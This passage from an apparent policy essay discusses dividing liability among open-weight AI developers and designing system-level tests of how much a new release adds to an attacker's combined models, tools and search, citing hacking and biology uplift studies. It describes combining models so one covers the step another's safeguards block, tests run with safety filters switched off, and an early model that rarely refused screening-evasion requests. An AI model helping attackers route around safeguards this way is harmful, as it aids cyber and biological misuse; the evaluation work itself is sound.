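The most obvious objection is that criminals, not the developers, carried out the attacks. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) answer that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm that third parties cause if its security was inadequate. They conclude that AI companies should likewise remain responsible for misuse of their systems. The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear operator can keep guarding its plant, while an open-weight developer gives up control of downloaded copies, though it does so by choice.

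The division also depends heavily on whether attackers count as participants. If we add them as a single sixth participant, the Shapley value assigns them 14.2 of the 20 points, which leaves less than six for all five developers together. One practical reason to leave attackers out is that victims can rarely collect money from them. But the result then shows how to divide compensation among developers, and it overstates their share of the blame.

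A further objection is that publishing a model is not careless in itself, whereas the campers were careless and the mines failed to protect their workers. The chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* argues that people's intentions affect both whether they acted wrongly in such cases and whether they owe compensation. Few developers intend to help attackers. A court could respond by dividing the harm only among developers that failed to take reasonable care. If only the fourth and fifth developers failed to do so, the court could treat the first three models as part of the baseline and divide the eight-point increase from 16% to 24%, assigning two points to the fourth developer and six to the fifth. It could also adjust the shares for how badly each behaved, an approach that Dehez and Ferey (2013) develop in *How to Share Joint Liability*.

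Even a fair division may be hard to enforce. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full amount from one wrongdoer, who then has to recover the others' shares from them. Attacks that the first model could have enabled account for $2 million of the $10 million in damage. If the other four developers were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the first could end up paying the full $2 million instead of its $400,000 share.

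Shapley charges can also discourage useful releases. The fifth model added four points of risk, but its developer is charged 9.1. If the model's benefits were worth six points of harm, publishing it would do more good than harm, but the developer would still lose by publishing it. By contrast, the first developer's charge would be four points if its model were the only one, and falls to 0.8 once the others publish, so a developer that expects imitators has less reason to be careful.

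These objections carry less weight if the money pays for defences. Airlines pay landing fees because they use the runway, not because they did something wrong. A government could use the same formula to make developers share the cost of faster software repairs or of screening DNA orders, without proving that any of them was at fault. It could collect only from developers within its jurisdiction, so it would still have to decide who pays the other developers' shares.

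## How can tests measure what a release adds to an attacker's whole set of tools?

Measuring what a release adds takes system-level testing, in which an assessor tests an attacker's whole set of models, tools and search twice, once with the new release and once without it. Most release assessments instead give each model the same tasks and compare the scores. This can understate the effect of a release, because one that barely beats existing models on its own may add much more when attackers use it alongside them.

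### Why single-model scores can mislead

Suppose the attack in the earlier invented example has two steps, and the attacker has to get through both:

| Model | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing open-weight model | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Closed model as served | 56% | 39% | 22% |
| New release | 40% | 60% | 24% |

The closed model does well at the first step, which looks harmless, but its safeguards block much of the second step. An attacker with search and both existing models would use the closed model for the first step and the existing open-weight one for the second, and would succeed 28% of the time (56% × 50%). After the release, the attacker could use the new model for the second step instead and would succeed 34% of the time (56% × 60%, rounded).

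The release therefore adds six points to what this attacker can do, although it beats the closed model by only two points and the older open-weight model by four. Under the earlier rule that a release may add at most five points, it would pass a comparison with either model but fail the system-level test. Comparing the release alone with the whole existing system would be even more misleading, because the release scores 24% and the system 28%, so the release would appear to add nothing.

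Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) warned in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that attackers could combine models to do harm that none of them would enable alone.

### Do models fill each other's gaps?

Some tests do measure this, and the clearest figures come from hacking. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models up to two hours on each of 898 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 120. GPT-5.5 could still help someone who already has Mythos Preview, because only 91 tasks were solved by both models. GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview had failed, which brought their combined total to 186. The other five models added four more.

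The extra successes were expensive. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average, so trying it on the 741 tasks that Mythos Preview failed would cost about $26,000, or nearly $900 for each extra success. A criminal with one valuable target might still consider that a good price.

The count of 29 tasks is also an upper estimate of how well the two models complement each other. Each model had one attempt per task, so Mythos Preview might have solved some of the 29 on a second try. The models ran in different scaffolds, and Mythos Preview had additional instructions. The researchers had switched off the developers' safety filters. When they turned OpenAI's filters back on and used ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. For an attacker who can't get round those filters, GPT-5.5 would have added none of the 29.

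Testers can compare a mix of systems with repeated runs of a single system to separate real differences between models from the luck of an extra attempt. *PatchIsland* (2026) did this with AI agents that repair software flaws. Each agent had five runs, after which most found no further repairs. The mix repaired up to 87 flaws, but the two weaker agents added at most three that the two strongest had missed.

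Other repair studies differ on how much models complement each other. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), the best of 13 approaches repaired 53 flaws, and all 13 together repaired 98. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 56 flaws and found only two flaws that just one model could patch. It concluded that combining the models would bring little benefit.

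These studies count what models achieve separately. Getting models to work together on one task can produce larger gains, or none. According to *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), eight agents running on a mix of models scored 14 percentage points higher on a logic test than eight running on the best single model. But in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), six mixed teams of three models played a game in which members had different roles, such as miner and warrior. All six scored lower on coordination than teams made up of copies of one model, by 3.3 points on average. Five had overall scores within 0.8 points of their baseline, so mixing models made little difference to the final result.

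An assessor therefore can't assume that a new model will add more in combination than it does alone. The six points in the example could easily have been zero, and the assessor could only find out by testing.

### A test with and without the release

A system-level test could have seven steps:

1. Fix the attacker's profile, including skill, money, time, access to closed models and need for secrecy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that every evaluation method has assumptions about the attacker built into it, and that these limit what its results can show. The assessor should also decide at this stage what counts as success and how large a gain would block the release.
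2. Build the best system this attacker could have without the release. A skilled team chooses the models, search tools and scaffold using practice tasks, and doesn't see the tasks in the final test.
3. Give old and new models equal elicitation. If the team fine-tunes the release, it should spend as much effort fine-tuning the existing open-weight models, which OpenAI did not do in its gpt-oss study.
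4. Rebuild the system around the release, then run both versions on the same tasks with the same total budget. The team needs freedom to change which model does what, as the attacker did in the two-step example. Equal budgets ensure that the new system doesn't win just by making more attempts.
5. Vary the other components, to find out which of them make the release more or less useful.
6. Run a frozen reference system on the same tasks, so that assessors can compare results from different years.
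7. Report the gain with its range of uncertainty, and describe the combinations the team tried.

Assessors in other fields already follow some of these rules. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for organisations that want to replace an existing work process with AI. The organisation would run the old and new systems with identical inputs and budgets and report the difference from each baseline separately. An attacker usually adds a new model to the old tools instead of replacing them, so tests of a release have to compare the old set of tools with the enlarged one.

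The fifth step can change the conclusion. If attackers in the two-step example always use the best available model for each step, the release adds anything from four to 20 points:

| Attacker's other tools | Without the release | With the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 4% | 24% | 20 points |
| Search and the existing open-weight model | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| Search and the closed model as served | 22% | 34% | 12 points |
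| All three | 28% | 34% | 6 points |

Adding a closed model to the baseline can make a release look safer or more dangerous, depending on what else the attacker has. For someone who otherwise has only search, it reduces the gain from the release from 20 points to 12. For someone who already runs the existing open-weight model, it increases the gain from four points to six, because the closed model gets this attacker to the second step more often.

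The scaffold, meaning the tools built around a model, also affects what an attacker can do with it. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) planted nine flaws in a small program and searched for them with a 1.2-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. The system found all nine when the model had a full set of hand-built tools around it. Without those tools, the model could not trigger any, though it pointed to two of the faulty lines.

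Conventional program analysis accounted for seven of the nine discoveries, and the one the researchers credited to the model duplicated another component's finding. An assessor who credited the model with all nine would greatly overstate what publishing it adds for people who already have the tools. The researchers had refined the tools on these same nine flaws, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the tools would perform on other software, and the gap between the two set-ups is more informative.

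A poor scaffold can also hide what a strong model adds. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested several models in several scaffolds in a hacking contest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 points in the best scaffold, while no model scored more than 900 in the worst. One model did about equally badly in every scaffold. A team that tested a strong release only in the worst scaffold might therefore conclude that it added almost nothing. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether different scaffolds fail on different tasks, because they seldom run more than one scaffold on the same set of tasks.

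The frozen reference system must use components that will still work in a few years. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the exact version of every model in a study. The 28% system in the example can't serve as the reference because it relies on a closed model, which the developer can change or withdraw. The assessor can use the 20% system instead if they save the weights, the scaffold and a copy of the search material.

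Testers will need new tasks over time, since old ones leak into training data. If the same reference system scores 20% on the original tasks and 27% on next year's set, the new tasks are probably easier, which would partly explain a higher score for the latest system. Without the reference score, the assessor might mistake the effect of easier tasks for growing risk.

### How error bars can hide a gain near the limit

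Even a well-designed test may not settle whether a gain is above or below the limit. Suppose the testers measure exactly 28% without the release and 34% with it, using separate random samples of attempts:

| Attempts with each system | 95% range for the gain | What it shows about a five-point limit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −3 to 15 points | Almost nothing |
| 1,000 | 2 to 10 points | The release adds something, but perhaps less than the limit |
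| 10,000 | 4.7 to 7.3 points | Probably above the limit |
| 40,000 | 5.4 to 6.6 points | Above the limit |

With 200 attempts, the measured gain breaks the rule but isn't statistically significant. AISI's network tests, with ten runs per model, can detect a large gap, but one lucky run raises a model's success rate by ten percentage points. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that single-run comparisons of hacking agents are unreliable.

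Running both systems on the same tasks gives a more precise estimate of the gain, because both then face the same hard tasks. Suppose that on 1,000 shared tasks, the new system solves 110 that the old one failed and fails 50 that the old one solved. The gain is still six points, but the range narrows to between 3.5 and 8.5 points. Testers still need many different tasks, since a thousand runs on one simulated network give a precise result only for that network.

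Before testing, an assessor can calculate a test's statistical power, which is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least 95% power at the usual 5% significance level, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Detecting a rise from 28% to 34% would then take about 1,540 attempts with each system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives more weight to avoiding false discoveries and sets a 0.5% significance level for new causal claims, which raises the number to about 2,350 at the same power. The first standard suits a safety test better, because a missed danger is permanent and a false alarm delays the release.

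Vaccaro and colleagues say researchers should plan for the smallest effect that would matter, and give a fivefold increase as an example. That might suit a comparison with novices who almost always fail, but it makes no sense when the baseline is a strong existing system. A success rate of 28% can't rise fivefold, and a rise of six percentage points is only about 1.2-fold. Assessors of new releases should set the smallest important effect in percentage points or in expected harm.

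They also recommend replacing "no significant difference" with an equivalence test, which supports a claim of safety only if the likely range of the effect falls within limits set beforehand. For a release, the upper end of the range would have to be below five points. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right for a severe and irreversible harm, but some acceptable releases will fail. A model that really adds two points would usually fail a test with 1,000 attempts per system, and would need about 3,600 for an 80% chance of passing. For less serious harms, the developer could instead publish unless the lower end of the range is above the limit. Either rule is defensible if the assessor chooses it before seeing the results.

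### What trials with people have measured

Randomised trials come closest to a test with and without a tool, because they assign the tool at random. The largest one in a physical biology laboratory ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

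Half the participants had only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. The others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and could use several at once. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result is much less reassuring than it sounds, because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% range for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's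 own summary, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect".

The researchers learned more from partial progress. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. System-level tests could also record how far each attempt gets, though the assessor would still need to know whether reaching a later step makes a successful attack more likely.

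AI has helped novices much more with work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those who could use several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that in a separate study by the UK's AI Security Institute, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus.

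The weaker laboratory result may reflect bad advice from the models as well as the novices' lack of practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the chat transcripts from the 2025 trial and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Models now give more accurate laboratory advice, so the trial may understate what the same novices could do with models from late 2026.

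Zhang and colleagues let people use several models because most earlier trials had tested one at a time, which missed how an attacker might check one model's answer against another's. But their trial and the laboratory one both compared a bundle of models with the internet alone, so neither can show what one more open-weight model would add for someone who already has the bundle. Measuring this would require a control group with all the existing models and a second group with the same models plus the release.

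Such a trial would also need many more people, because the effect of one more model is likely to be smaller than the effect of AI as a whole. With 77 people in each group, the chance of detecting a rise from 28% to 34% would be only about 13%.

People may also use the models badly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them, so a trial of assisted novices alone would understate what a better-organised attacker could do. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone and people with AI. For a release, the assessor could test AI alone and people with AI, each with and without the new model, which makes four groups.

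### Cost and the endless choice of combinations

Tests on AI agents are cheaper than trials with people, but large samples are still expensive. A run on AISI's simulated network with Claude Opus cost $85. At that price, 1,000 attempts with each of two systems would cost $170,000. The 40,000 attempts per system needed to confirm a gain just above the limit would cost $6.8 million, before any fine-tuning or staff time. Most developers could not afford to repeat that for every combination of tools.

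Trials with people can also take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Developers may publish several stronger models in that time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to human uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction is alarming. This would save money, but few trials exist so far, and predictions based on single models could miss the effect of combining models.

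Testers can't try every combination of models. Choosing three from 20 gives 1,140 possible teams, even before testers vary the scaffold or which model does which step. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) offers one way to narrow the search. Its method profiles each model separately, measures how often different models fail on the same questions, and then builds a small team by greedy search, adding one model at a time. In the paper's experiments, these teams consistently beat teams chosen only for their members' individual scores. A greedy search can still miss models that are useful only as a pair.

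Missing a combination of tools can bias the result in either direction. Riegler and colleagues stress that a developer's test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since someone with a better scaffold may get more out of it. The difference between two such lower bounds is not itself a lower bound. It will be too high if testers overlook a better way to use the old tools, and too low if they overlook a better way to use the new model. A developer could exploit this by putting far more effort into the baseline system than into the one with the release. Having the same team build both under the same budget reduces the problem, and outside experts could try to improve either system before the final run.

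### Hazardous results and substitutes for real harm

A successful test can be dangerous, because finding the best existing system requires working out how to combine public tools into something that may be more harmful than anything attackers have assembled. Testers can publish the gain and its uncertainty without the details, but then outsiders can't check their work. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep study plans in access-controlled repositories and have independent experts review the methods before data collection begins. This would let a few trusted people see the details, but it would not help critics who distrust the institutes.

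Testers also can't measure the real harm directly, so they use safer substitutes. The laboratory trial used a harmless virus that carried a fluorescent protein, and it supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues turned standard security protections back on for tasks that the models had already solved. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Results on undefended software may therefore be poor evidence of how often the two models together would succeed against a well-defended target.

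Vaccaro and colleagues would accept a substitute task only after showing that it predicts performance on similar tasks it was not fitted to. Their suggested minimum is an R² above 0.25, which could leave nearly three quarters of the variation in performance on those tasks unexplained. That is a low bar for a decision about mass-casualty weapons. Nobody can ethically test whether results on similar safe tasks carry over to the dangerous one.

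### Who could run a shared reference system

If every developer built its own attacker system, their results would be hard to compare. A shared system would solve this, but its operator would need access to closed models under realistic conditions, access to new open-weight models before release, and staff who can be trusted with dangerous methods.

Outside testers have already had some of this access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one OpenAI model with full production safeguards, with its biology classifiers switched off, and with no biological safeguards. SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. During the tests, it found that an early version with the classifiers off rarely refused requests about evading screening, and OpenAI supplied an updated version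 that refused all of them. A reference system would need this range of access to several companies' models and permission to use them together.

The operator would also have to keep up with changes to the scaffold, the software around the models. Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever builds the scaffold should have a duty to assess the complete system, because they control what it can do and can foresee the result. EU law doesn't clearly assign this duty. The European Commission's one-third threshold, for example, measures computing power used for training, and a scaffold uses none. The proposed duty would apply to people who report or rely on capability figures, such as evaluators and companies that build products on a model. It would not stop criminals from building scaffolds in private, so the operator would still have to guess what they can build.

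The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI are the most plausible bodies to run these tests, as they already test both open-weight and closed models. Chinese companies may be reluctant to give British or American officials their weights before publication. In those cases, the institutes could test the model through the developer's own service, as they did with Kimi K3, and repeat the tests once the weights are public.

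Each government could also run its own copy of the reference system on a shared set of harmless tasks. If two institutes measured gains of two and six points from the same release, they would have to find out whether the difference came from chance, the scaffold or the effort each team put in.
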